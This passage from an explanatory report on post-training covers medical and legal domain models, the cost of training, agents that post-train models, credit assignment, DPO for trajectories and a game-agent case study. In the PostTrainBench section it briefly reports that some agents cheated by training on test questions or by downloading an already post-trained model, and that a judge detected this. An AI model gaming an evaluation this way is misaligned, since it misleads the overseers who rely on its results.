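Medical training added 6.8 points, a statistically significant gain. Retrieval did not significantly change either model's score, but it changed many answers. With the retrieved passages, Gemma got 156 questions right that it had got wrong without them, and 145 wrong that it had got right.

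The retrieved passages came from explanations written for a different set of exam questions. They rarely settled the question, because these questions usually require combining several findings about a patient. Buskila also notes that a model this small may struggle to use three extra passages while working out an answer. The result is useful to a clinic that runs a small model on its own computer, but it does not show that retrieval fails with larger models or better sources.

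*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested a task where the right documents do contain the answer. The researchers asked models to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which are papers that combine the results of earlier studies. The models worked first from each paper's title alone and then with summaries of studies to draw on. Three model judges scored the conclusions from 0 to 5.

| What the model received | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini Flash 2.5 |
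|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, with step-by-step prompting | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.27 | 2.90 |
| Five search results per query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 2.53 | 3.03 |
| Ten search results per query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 2.63 | 3.17 |
| Summaries of exactly the right studies | 2.58 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.16 |

MedGemma's lead over Gemma shrank from 0.40 points to a statistically insignificant 0.14 when both models had the right studies. Ha and colleagues conclude that good retrieval is more worthwhile than medical training. However, the lead was still 0.31 points with five search results per query, which is closer to how a working system would operate, so medical training may still help when the search is imperfect.

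In the table, Qwen3 8B, a general model with less than a third of MedGemma's parameters, matched MedGemma when both had the right studies. Gemini Flash 2.5, also a general model, scored higher with only the title than MedGemma did with all the evidence. The judges included larger relatives of both general models and may have favoured them. People with medical or biological training scored a sample of the Gemma and MedGemma conclusions, and their scores tracked the judges' fairly well, but they did not score the other models' conclusions.

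Retrieval can also make answers worse if the sources are wrong. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in the study summaries, every model wrote a conclusion based on the false evidence and scored about 1, worse than with no evidence. A hospital that relies on retrieval therefore has to keep its sources accurate and up to date.

### A case where medical training made the model worse

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the general eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. They used two tasks built from health records, which should suit a medical model. In the first, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the second, they had to decide whether a term in a clinical note was jargon that an ordinary reader would probably not understand.

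The general model did better than UltraMedical on both tasks. It chose the right definition 76.1 per cent of the time, against 74.1 for UltraMedical, a gap small enough to be chance. It scored 58.8 per cent on identifying jargon, against 53.1 for UltraMedical, and guessing would score 50.

The errors explain most of the second gap. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 terms that the general model got right, and in 367 of those cases it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. The general model made 197 errors that UltraMedical avoided, nearly all of them missed jargon. Medical training had mainly made the model more likely to label a word in a clinical note as jargon, and the model was also more confident when it was wrong.

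Keng and Sun then found that the parts of the network that contributed to answers about jargon were largely the same in both models. They closed the gap with the general model by changing how much weight those parts carried. UltraMedical therefore seems to have kept the relevant knowledge but used it badly. This would still be a problem for a hospital that wanted to simplify records for patients, because the model would explain words that need no explanation.

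### Why the medical studies disagree

Jeong and colleagues examined models from 2023 and 2024, most of which had been trained on public papers that were probably already in their starting models' training data. Warner and colleagues left out older medical models as outdated, so the two studies have no models in common. MedGemma, the only medical family that appears in several of the newer studies, has fairly consistent results. It beats Gemma when both answer without documents, and its lead shrinks when both are given the right ones.

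Scoring also affects the comparison. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models were especially likely to ignore formatting instructions while still choosing the correct option. Their grader accepted either the letter or the full text of the answer, but the stricter grading in the 2024 study would mark some of these answers wrong.

Jeong and colleagues also counted a win, tie or loss separately for each dataset. If a medical model scores one point higher on every one of 19 benchmarks, this method may record 19 ties, while a score that combines the benchmarks will show a small but steady gain. Both results could be right, because the medical training would have helped, but too little to detect on any single benchmark.

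A hospital is most likely to benefit from training a model for medicine when the model is small and has to answer from memory. The case for this training is weaker if the model can search reliable documents or if the hospital can use a much stronger general model.

### Thomson's legal results

The most detailed evidence on law comes from a single developer. Chen and colleagues tested Thomson-1.0-Large, the model it was trained from and several rivals on the same prompts, with the same tools when a test allowed them. The models included GLM-5.2, a general model released in June 2026 that anyone can download, and Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest overall average.

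| Test | Starting model (Qwen3.5-397B) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 75.2 |
| Harvey's legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Tax average | 81.8 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

Thomson improved on its starting model in all ten legal tests. The largest gain was 15 points, on a benchmark of legal agent tasks from the legal software company Harvey. The average gain on the other nine tests was about four points.

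The average over 24 tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but just over half of that rise came from two large gains outside law, in political neutrality and handling long documents. Most of the loss in coding came from a set of 89 computer terminal tasks, where the score fell from 54.0 to 48.3, a drop of about five tasks. Thomson scored 33.2 against 33.8 on fixing real software bugs.

Thomson's lead in law over the newer models is very small. It is 0.3 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on average, so a firm could have had nearly the same legal scores by downloading that model, which is also much better at coding. The training may still have been worthwhile, because Thomson may be cheaper to run and Thomson Reuters can apply the same recipe to a newer starting model. Thomson's gain over its starting model, which best measures the effect of the training, is much larger than its gain over what a firm could otherwise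 have used.

### The blind comparison by lawyers

Chen and colleagues also had 35 attorney editors compare Thomson with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The editors wrote 3,035 tasks based on how they would use a language model at work, and about two-thirds of the tasks were legal. For each task, they saw two answers side by side, without the models' names, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

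| Opponent | Legal: Thomson preferred / tie / opponent preferred (%) | General: Thomson preferred / tie / opponent preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63 / 8 / 29 | 59 / 13 / 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 / 10 / 33 | 47 / 19 / 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64 / 9 / 28 | 43 / 18 / 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 / 10 / 26 | 46 / 17 / 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 / 16 / 30 | 50 / 19 / 31 |

These leads are much larger than the benchmarks would suggest, but the systems had different tools. Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals searched the web, so the study compares complete products. Bridgewater's comparison with commercial models was similarly uneven.

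The lawyers also rated each answer separately. Thomson scored within about two and a half points of every rival on legal soundness, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol. It led its rivals by 5 to 10 points on completeness and by 6 to 9 on usefulness.

The legal databases may not explain this result. Chen and colleagues also compared the full Thomson system with reduced versions of itself. On legal tasks, the full system won 57 to 24 per cent against a version with only news search, but only 41 to 40 per cent against a version with no tools and without the full system's detailed instructions. News search may have distracted the model from legal questions, or the lawyers who read the answers may not have given much credit for better sources.

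The study also doesn't compare Thomson's model with the original Qwen model using the same tools and instructions, so its results can't show how much of the lawyers' preference came from post-training.

### What the improvement cost

Thomson's final training run took three weeks and cost under $450,000, out of a total of roughly $40 million. Repeating a recipe that already works would cost roughly as much as that final run. The total also includes the staff, experiments, domain experts and outside vendors needed to find the recipe. Chen and colleagues say that most of the $40 million went on reusable research and infrastructure, so a second model should cost far less.

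A cheaper alternative is to spend more computation on each answer. The researchers had the original Qwen model write three answers to each question and then combine them into a fourth. This raised its average score across four groups of tests from 65.1 to 71.2. Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer, at about a quarter of the running cost.

Chen and colleagues present this as a win for post-training, which it is on average, but the extra computation closed about nine-tenths of the gap. The original model also scored higher on two of the four groups, legal reasoning and factual accuracy. Most of Thomson's remaining advantage came from a contract-checking test. A firm with a few hundred difficult questions a month might do better to pay for longer computation, while one with millions of documents has more reason to train, because it pays for training once and saves on every document afterwards.

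### Agents that do the post-training

Much of the $40 million went to paying people to design and run experiments, and AI agents can now do some of this work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do it. Each agent was given a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. It then had to find data, write the training code and return a better model on its own. The GPU time for each attempt cost at most about $30.

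The comparison covered four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' own post-training had raised scores the least. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reported newer results on the same benchmarks.

| Who did the post-training | Overall | Function calling | Graduate science | Creative writing |
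|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 25.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 47.1 | 28.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 92.0 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 | 85.0 | 36.2 | 70.2 |

Agents that post-train models do best on function calling, where a model must turn a request into a correctly formatted command for software. In one case from the March study, a version of Gemma post-trained by an agent scored 89 per cent on this test, while Google's post-trained version scored 67 per cent. Google was training a general assistant, whereas the agent had only one benchmark to improve, which is the same advantage any specialised model has over a general one.

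The low scores of the base models make the gains look larger than they are. The graduate science questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The base models scored 8.5, which means they often failed to give an answer in the required form. When Rank and colleagues gave the untrained models worked examples and a more suitable prompt format, their overall score rose to 18.1. The best agent in March therefore beat good prompting by only about five points, though the November results beat it by much more.

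TrainExplorer improves on ordinary agents by organising the work differently. One agent first picks possible methods from a library of more than 300 papers. Other agents then change either the data or the training method, but not both at once, and record how the score changes. With the same language model, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 and an ordinary coding agent scored 31.7. The ordinary agent tended to keep adjusting the first method it tried.

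These scores should be read with some caution because the agents could test their models on the target benchmark during the ten hours and keep whichever version happened to score best. Some agents broke the rules by training on test questions or downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained. When a model judge detected this, the attempt received the untrained model's score.

Companies are beginning to sell this kind of automated specialisation. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes a system that adapts open models to a customer's tasks. Noeri reports that its version of a DeepSeek model fully passed 40.5 per cent of Harvey's legal agent tasks at $0.92 a task, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 18.5 per cent at $6.40. Thomson's score of 85.7 on Harvey's tasks is not comparable with these pass rates, and probably includes credit for partly correct work.

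Noeri's results justify an independent test, but they are not yet good evidence that post-training helps. The company chose the rivals and ran the comparison itself. It also changed both the model and the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. On a set of finance and law questions, the adapted system scored 66.0 per cent and the original DeepSeek model scored 48.7 per cent, but a better harness could account for much of that difference. A customer could check this by running the original model in Noeri's harness.

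## What changes when the model acts instead of answers

In every method described so far, a model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a label or a score. Jelley and colleagues map this pattern almost one-to-one onto the training of a game-playing agent.

| Training a model to answer | Training an agent to act |
|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Recorded human play |
| Prompt | First observation, plus any earlier observations and actions |
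| Answer | Trajectory |
| Example answers | Demonstrations |
| Two answers to one prompt | Two trajectories from the same start |
| Score for an answer | Score for a trajectory |

The table works well as a training plan, but one important difference is that an agent produces a trajectory together with its environment, while a model writes an answer alone. The steps in a trajectory are also harder to reorder than the sentences in an answer. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) points out that two sentences describing a picture can often swap places, but a robot must reach for a cup before it can grasp it.

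### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of acting step by step is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has five parts:

- **States:** the situations the agent can be in.
- **Actions:** what the agent can do.
- **Transition rule:** the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.
- **Reward:** a number for each step.
- **Starting states:** the situations an attempt can begin in, with their probabilities.

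"Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to predicting the next state. Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

Answering one prompt for one score is the simplest case, with a single step and no next state. Writing token by token is also an MDP, but an unusually predictable one. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token, and the next state as the old text with that token added.

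An agent that has to send the buyer's notice by courier faces less certainty. It can ask for a collection today on a courier firm's website, but whether a slot is free depends on other customers, so the same action on the same page can succeed one day and fail the next. The agent may also see only part of the state. The website shows free slots but not how many other people are about to book them.

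### How small errors compound

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the attempt, it completes a 50-step task about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and a 200-step task about 13 per cent of the time. To complete nine out of ten 50-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

The ability to recover from mistakes helps as much as accuracy. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but repairs four out of five mistakes also succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Some mistakes cannot be repaired, though. *TSR* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, gives the example of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a box pushed into a corner can never come out. An agent likewise cannot unsend a notice, whereas a chatbot can correct a wrong sentence in its next one.

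The 61 per cent figure assumes that the agent is equally reliable in every state it reaches before its first mistake, but an agent trained by imitation may not be. Skilled people rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from it. A small error takes the agent into a state that its training data barely covers, where it is more likely to make another error and move further from the states it was trained on. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010.

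In the worst case, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step until its first mistake, then gets every later step wrong. Over 50 steps it makes about 11 errors on average, compared with 0.5 if it recovered at once. Over 100 steps it makes about 37, so doubling the task length more than triples the errors.

Jelley and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch in their game, where the recordings gave the agent a history of earlier play but live tests started it with an empty memory. They also found that an agent with broad pre-training could often recover after drifting from its demonstrations, and did so better than one trained on the demonstrations alone. Ordinary players' mistakes may be useful here, because the recordings also show how people recover from them.

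DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, deals with drift. The current policy acts, and an expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The policy then trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text. The student writes, and the teacher assesses each token. RL also trains the agent in states it reaches by itself, but without an expert to show it the right action.

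### Deciding which action deserves the credit

A trajectory can contain hundreds of actions and end with a single score. Working out how much each action contributed to that score is called *credit assignment*. *TSR* describes a web agent that has to search for an item, open its page, choose the right colour and click "buy". If the agent gets every step right except the last click, it scores zero, the same as an agent that searched for the wrong item.

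GRPO's comparisons within a group partly solve this problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds and all eight begin with the same search, the advantages for that search add up to zero, so they create no net pressure to change it. But attempts soon diverge, and *RTPO* (2026) argues that a trajectory's score is then a poor measure of any one turn, because the score also reflects the situation the agent was already in and later chance events.

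Comparing actions is fairer when they are taken from the same state. A developer can return the agent to that state, try each action and let the agent finish several times. If the agent succeeds in six of eight attempts after opening the right product page, and in one of eight after opening a similar page, choosing the right page raised its success rate by 62.5 percentage points. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for mathematics that scores a step by the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) likewise compares branches from the same state, using only the final outcome of each.

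Returning to an earlier state is easy in a simulator but difficult on a live website or with a physical robot. Another approach is to divide the task into stages. Xu and colleagues divide moving a cup into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing, and they compare two attempts at a stage only if the previous stage succeeded. This assigns credit more precisely, but someone has to write rules that detect where each stage ends.

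A single score for the whole trajectory can be enough when the task is short, its outcome is clear and the agent can make many attempts. Over many attempts, the effects of irrelevant actions tend to cancel out, as the effects of irrelevant paragraphs do in GRPO. Jelley and colleagues used one score per trajectory for a task that took about ten seconds. They saw little need to assign credit step by step because the reward came only at the end and they wanted to reinforce the whole behaviour.

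Labels on whole outputs can also teach a model which parts matter. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on comparisons of summaries. They then altered a correct summary so that a $38,000 job offer became $250,000 and an entry-level position became a management one. The model's token-by-token log-ratios picked out both false details, although the training labels applied only to whole summaries. One illustrative example in text is weak evidence that the same happens over hundreds of actions.

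### Extending DPO to trajectories

DPO's log-ratios need the probability of each output. For a trajectory, that probability also depends on the environment:

P(trajectory) = π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

Here s is a state, a is an action and π is the policy. The developer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, written P(s₂|s₁, a₁) and so on, but does not need them. Both policies act in the same environment, so these probabilities cancel:

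log-ratio of a trajectory = Σ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

Suppose the new policy opens the right courier form with probability 0.4, and the reference policy with probability 0.2. The website then offers a slot with probability 0.7, whichever policy is acting. The new policy accepts it with probability 0.6, and the reference policy with probability 0.5. The ratio for the whole trajectory is (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 2.4, and the 0.7 cancels.

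For a language-model agent, the sum covers only the tokens the model writes, so *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) leaves text from the environment out of the loss. Otherwise, training would treat a tool's output as if the model had written it.

Xiong and colleagues tested this form of DPO on models that solve maths problems by writing and running code. They marked trajectories as good or bad by their final answers alone and collected new ones as the model improved. One seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, already trained with SFT, improved from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on school maths problems and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on harder ones.

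### When luck looks like skill

The cancellation makes the loss easy to compute, but it doesn't guarantee that training leads to the best policy. Whether it does depends on how the log-ratios relate to reward.

Let V(s) be the value of a state, which is the total reward the best policy can expect from there on, minus its KL penalty. Let Q(s, a) be the expected value of taking action a in that state. The best policy, π*, then satisfies:

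β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent could expect in that state. GRPO's comparison with the group average is a rough estimate of this advantage.

In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, Q(s, a) is the reward for the step plus the value of the next state. Adding up the steps cancels all the values in between. For a trajectory that runs to the end of the task, this leaves:

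total reward = V(start) + β × Σ log-ratios

Two trajectories from the same start share V(start), so it cancels when DPO compares them, as Z did for single answers.

In a random environment, Q(s, a) is an average over several possible next states, but the agent reaches only one of them. Xiong and colleagues show that this adds another term:

total reward = V(start) + β × Σ log-ratios + luck

At each step, luck is the value of the state the agent reached minus the average value of the states it could have reached. The DPO loss leaves this term out, so Xiong and colleagues consider the loss valid only in deterministic environments. Their maths agents work in such an environment because the same code gives the same result. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) also assumes that software engineering is deterministic, though this would not hold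 for a test that depends on timing or a network connection. A conversation with a person is not deterministic, and for such cases Xiong and colleagues suggest training a separate model to estimate the luck.

A two-step example shows the effect. The courier agent first chooses firm A or firm B and sees whether that firm has a slot today. It then books or gives up. The reward is 1 if the notice goes out today and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses at random in both steps, and β is 0.1.

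If firm A always has a slot and firm B never does, the formula without luck is exact. Under the best policy, the log-ratios multiplied by β add up to 0.14 for choosing A and booking, and to −0.86 for choosing B and giving up. These sums differ by 1, the same as the difference in reward.

Now suppose firm A has a slot 80 per cent of the time and firm B 20 per cent. Finding a slot has a value of 0.1 × log(½e¹⁰ + ½) = 0.93 and finding none has a value of 0, so choosing A has a value of 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.74 and choosing B has a value of 0.19. The table compares a lucky trajectory through B with an unlucky one through A. The entries are rounded, so a column may be out by 0.01.

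| | B has a slot, agent books | A has no slot, agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| β × log-ratio for choosing the firm | −0.49 | 0.07 |
| β × log-ratio for the second action | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Luck | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| **Total reward** | **1** | **0** |

A judge who compares trajectories by their results will usually prefer the one through B. DPO then makes the agent more likely to choose B, even though the best policy chooses A more than 99 per cent of the time.

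More pairs would help here because firm A succeeds more often, but they do not always help. A gamble that gains 2 points 60 per cent of the time and loses 10 points otherwise loses 2.8 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who compares results prefers a winning gamble to doing nothing 88 per cent of the time and almost never prefers a losing one, so the judge prefers the gamble in about 53 per cent of all comparisons. DPO would therefore make the agent gamble more often than the reference policy does, however many pairs it trained on.

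Researchers also disagree about whether the normalising terms cancel. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, argue that they do not, because each term depends on the current state. Their method limits how far the policy's visits to each state-action pair can move from the reference policy's, and it adjusts for trajectory length. In the deterministic derivation above, the later terms cancel within each trajectory, so this objection seems less serious there. The length adjustment may still be useful, because one trajectory can be much longer than another.

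### What people compare when they judge behaviour

The calculations above assume that people prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. Christiano and colleagues made this assumption about the short clips in their experiments, and most later work followed them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is *regret*, the value lost by taking actions worse than the best available:

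regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Without the KL penalty, choosing firm A is worth 0.8 and choosing firm B is worth 0.2, so the lucky trajectory through B has a regret of 0.6. The unlucky trajectory has no regret, because giving up loses no reward when there is no slot. A judge who compares total reward would prefer the lucky trajectory 73 per cent of the time, while a judge who compares regret would prefer the unlucky one 65 per cent of the time.

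This difference determines whether DPO works in a random environment. The best policy's log-ratios match advantages even when transitions are random, and regret is the negative of the total advantage. If people judge by regret, luck does not affect their labels, and a loss based on log-ratios is correct. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this to train a policy directly from comparisons of behaviour. DPO for single answers is the special case in which both clips are one step long and start from the same state.

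Clips that stop before the end of a task show why regret is plausible. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before it hits, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher reward within its clip, but most people would probably say the second was driven better.

Knox and colleagues tested the regret and total-reward theories on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short routes for a delivery van on a grid. Regret predicted the choices better, with a loss of 0.57 (equivalent to giving people's actual choices a probability of roughly 57 per cent), against 0.62 for total reward (54 per cent) and 0.69 for a coin toss (50 per cent). Neither theory predicted individual choices well.

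The difference was larger when the researchers used the preferences to train agents. With small training sets, assuming that preferences reflect regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often. With large ones, both assumptions worked, but the total-reward method needed extra comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to help it. Without them, it did worse than moving at random.

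However, the van's movements were deterministic, so the experiment cannot show whether people ignore luck. In such a task, a clip's regret depends only on the value of its first state, the reward within it and the value of its last state. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people consider where a clip leaves the agent. The theories agree when two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no randomness, so the dispute hardly affects ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers.

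The experiments with contrastive preference learning do not settle the matter either. Hejna and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on five of six simulated robot tasks, but a program had generated the preferences from regret. These results show that the method works if people judge by regret, but they do not test whether people judge that way. Results with real human preferences were mixed. The method scored 109 on one hopping task, against 87 and 89 for two methods that learn a reward model first. On one walking task it scored 48, against 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels did not reflect regret, because one person had produced them by following rules planned in advance.

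Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that learning from regret requires the judge to understand the environment correctly. Suppose a robot has to reach treasure on the right side of a grid. A judge who wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge reappears on the right may prefer a move to the left. An agent that knows the real layout, and assumes the judge does too, will conclude that the judge wants something on the left.

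One proposal is to assume that people judge an agent's behaviour by adding the reward so far to the future reward they expect. The agent then learns the judge's goals separately from the judge's expectations, so a false belief about the environment need not become a false goal. A mathematical proof and simulations support this. Judges' false beliefs still matter for specialised agents, because developers often want an agent to handle situations that its judges do not fully understand.

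People's choices may also depend on how developers ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training people to use either total reward or regret shifted their choices towards that rule in the same task. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices significantly towards total reward, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not shift them significantly towards regret.

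The researchers also tried two questions in a version of the delivery game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. With ten people per group, neither question significantly shifted choices towards the rule it was meant to encourage. Asking which path people would prefer "to start with" was intended to make them consider the van's final position, but it shifted their choices towards regret. A developer who wants judges to ignore luck therefore cannot rely on wording alone, and should check how the judges label good decisions that turn out badly.

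## The language-model procedure applied to a game agent

Jelley and colleagues chose a task small enough that they could measure the effect of each training stage. They used *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four console game from 2020. Players begin a match at one of four nearby points on a small island and run to one of three jumppads, which throw them onto different parts of the main map. Human players use all three. The researchers wanted an agent that always went to one chosen pad, the left one in some experiments and the right one in others.

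The agent had the same information as a player. It received the screen image ten times a second, but not its own coordinates. It controlled twelve buttons and two joysticks. A good run takes about ten seconds, or roughly 100 decisions. An agent that acts at random never reaches a pad.

### From recorded play to a competent agent

The pre-training data came from 71,940 recordings of individual players, 9,875 hours in all. A network with 103 million parameters learned to predict each player's next action from the previous three seconds of play. It reached a pad in 56 per cent of 1,000 test runs, most often the middle pad, which human players also favour. Some of the failures probably occurred because the recordings contained all thirteen of the game's characters, while the tests used only one, called Ninja.

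For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers picked 300 recordings of Ninja reaching a pad, 100 for each pad. Training on these took less than an hour on four GPUs and raised the success rate to 89 per cent, and the runs were spread more evenly across the pads. A network of the same size trained only on the 300 recordings failed about twice as often. When that agent missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it kept running into the wall, whereas the pre-trained agent sometimes turned round and came back.

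### Scoring attempts with the agent's own representations

The researchers then had the fine-tuned agent play 2,400 more times, and used 1,000 of these attempts to train reward models and 1,400 to test them. A program ranked the attempts, putting those that reached the chosen pad at the top, those that reached another pad next, and those that reached none at the bottom. Within each group, it ranked faster attempts higher. Each pair of attempts gives one comparison, so 1,000 attempts give about 500,000 comparisons and 15 give about 100.

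The researchers trained the reward model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, using the fine-tuned agent's internal representations as input instead of raw screenshots. They ran each attempt through the agent and recorded its representation of every moment, the numbers from which it would normally choose an action. They kept the agent's weights frozen and trained a small network to turn these representations into one score. With about 100 comparisons, which the researchers estimated a person could label in under an hour, the reward model ranked more than 90 per cent of unseen pairs correctly.

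The agent's representations help the reward model because they have already reduced the picture to what matters for playing. Each screenshot contains 49,152 numbers, most of which describe scenery. To imitate players, the agent had to work out where it was and where it was heading. The same information determines whether an attempt was good, so the reward model only has to learn how to combine it.

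As a control, the researchers trained reward models on fixed random projections of the screenshots, and these did worse at every dataset size. The control was somewhat weak because each projection covered a single frame and had half as many numbers as the agent's representation, which covered three seconds of play. An untrained network of the same design would have better tested how much imitation contributed.

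As the data grew, the control's accuracy for the right pad fell to about 20 per cent, far below chance. The researchers suspect that it learned to reward a starting point instead of the destination, because 84 per cent of the successful runs to the right pad began at the same place. The reward model built on the agent's representations did not have this problem.

### Reinforcement learning with a head start

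During reinforcement learning, the agent played 9,600 attempts, about a day of real-time play. The reward model scored each attempt, and the policy changed after every 16, which made 600 updates. The algorithm was REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than GRPO. For each attempt it increases:

score × Σ log π(action | recent observations)

The researchers scaled the scores to between 0 and 1, so an attempt that scored 0.9 had nine times the weight of one that scored 0.1. They trained only the last part of the network, which turns representations into actions. They did not need a KL penalty, probably because so little of the network could change.

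The agent learned to reach the left pad consistently even with the reward model trained on 100 comparisons, but this took most of the 600 updates. To speed it up, Jelley and colleagues added a stage called *preference fine-tuning*. They used the reward model to score the attempts it had been trained on, kept the top 20 per cent, and trained the agent to imitate them. About 300 of the 1,000 attempts would have reached the left pad, so the top 200 should be nearly all successes, and mostly fast ones. The stage needs no new gameplay and takes less than an hour of computation. It improved the later RL results with every reward model.

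### Why the right jumppad was harder

Without preference fine-tuning, the agent reached the right pad only about 40 per cent of the time after the same day of RL. The two pads look equally difficult, and the reward model was about as accurate for both. The difference came from the agent's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning. Its runs to the left pad were spread fairly evenly across all four starting points, but only 1 per cent of its successful runs to the right pad began from the two starting points on the right.

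A rough calculation suggests that RL had few successes from the right-hand starts to reinforce. Suppose 30 per cent of all attempts reached the right pad. If 1 per cent of those successes came from the right-hand starts, where half of all attempts begin, an attempt from the right succeeded about 0.6 per cent of the time. A batch of 16 contains about eight such attempts, so only about one batch in 20 would include a success from the right. An agent that learned the task perfectly from the left-hand starts and not at all from the others would reach the pad 50 per cent of the time, which is not far from the actual result.

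The ranking may have made this worse, because it placed reaching a wrong pad above reaching none. From a right-hand start, the best score the agent regularly earned was for reaching a wrong pad, so RL could make it go there more reliably.

To test this explanation, the researchers applied RL to the base agent, which had not been fine-tuned on the 300 recordings. It learned the two pads at more similar rates, but more slowly and with lower final success. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore made the agent more competent while removing some of the variety that RL needed.

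Preference fine-tuning solved the problem, and the agent then learned to reach the right pad reliably within the same day of play. This is slightly surprising, because nearly all the successful runs it could imitate began on the left. Imitating them may have given the agent a general tendency to head for the right pad, so that it succeeded often enough from the other starts for RL to reinforce the behaviour. Balancing the demonstrations by starting point as well as destination would be another precaution. Three hundred recordings would allow 25 for each of the twelve combinations.

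Language models show a similar trade-off. In the mathematics experiments of *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), models trained on varied examples scored 5 per cent lower than models trained on repeated ones after SFT, but 5.94 per cent higher after RL. *SED-SFT* (2026) proposes adding a term to the SFT loss that keeps several continuations likely, but only where the text leaves room for choice. *PriFT* (2026) compares several kinds of SFT as preparation for RL. One alternative to ordinary SFT produced a model that was better at first but improved less with RL. PriFT's own method kept more variety, and on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model its best version finished about five points ahead of the strongest alternative.

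Imitation does not always reduce variety. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that SFT on diverse solutions from outside sources increased the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts, while RL made the model more reliable but less varied. The coverage of the examples therefore seems to matter more than whether the model learns by imitation.

### What the experiment did not test

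A program generated the preference labels in *Bleeding Edge*, so they contained no mistakes or disagreements. If a program can detect which pad the agent reached, a developer could use that check directly as the reward. Human preferences are more useful for goals that are hard to program, such as a style of play, but the experiment did not include such a goal.

The task also lasted only ten seconds and used one map and one character. Because RL changed only the last part of the network, the experiment gives little evidence of how much an agent forgets when all its weights can change. Two projects from 2022 provide evidence on longer tasks and on real human feedback.

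### A longer task in Minecraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft within ten minutes of entering a new world. The task can take 12,000 actions, and each tool requires materials gathered with an earlier one.

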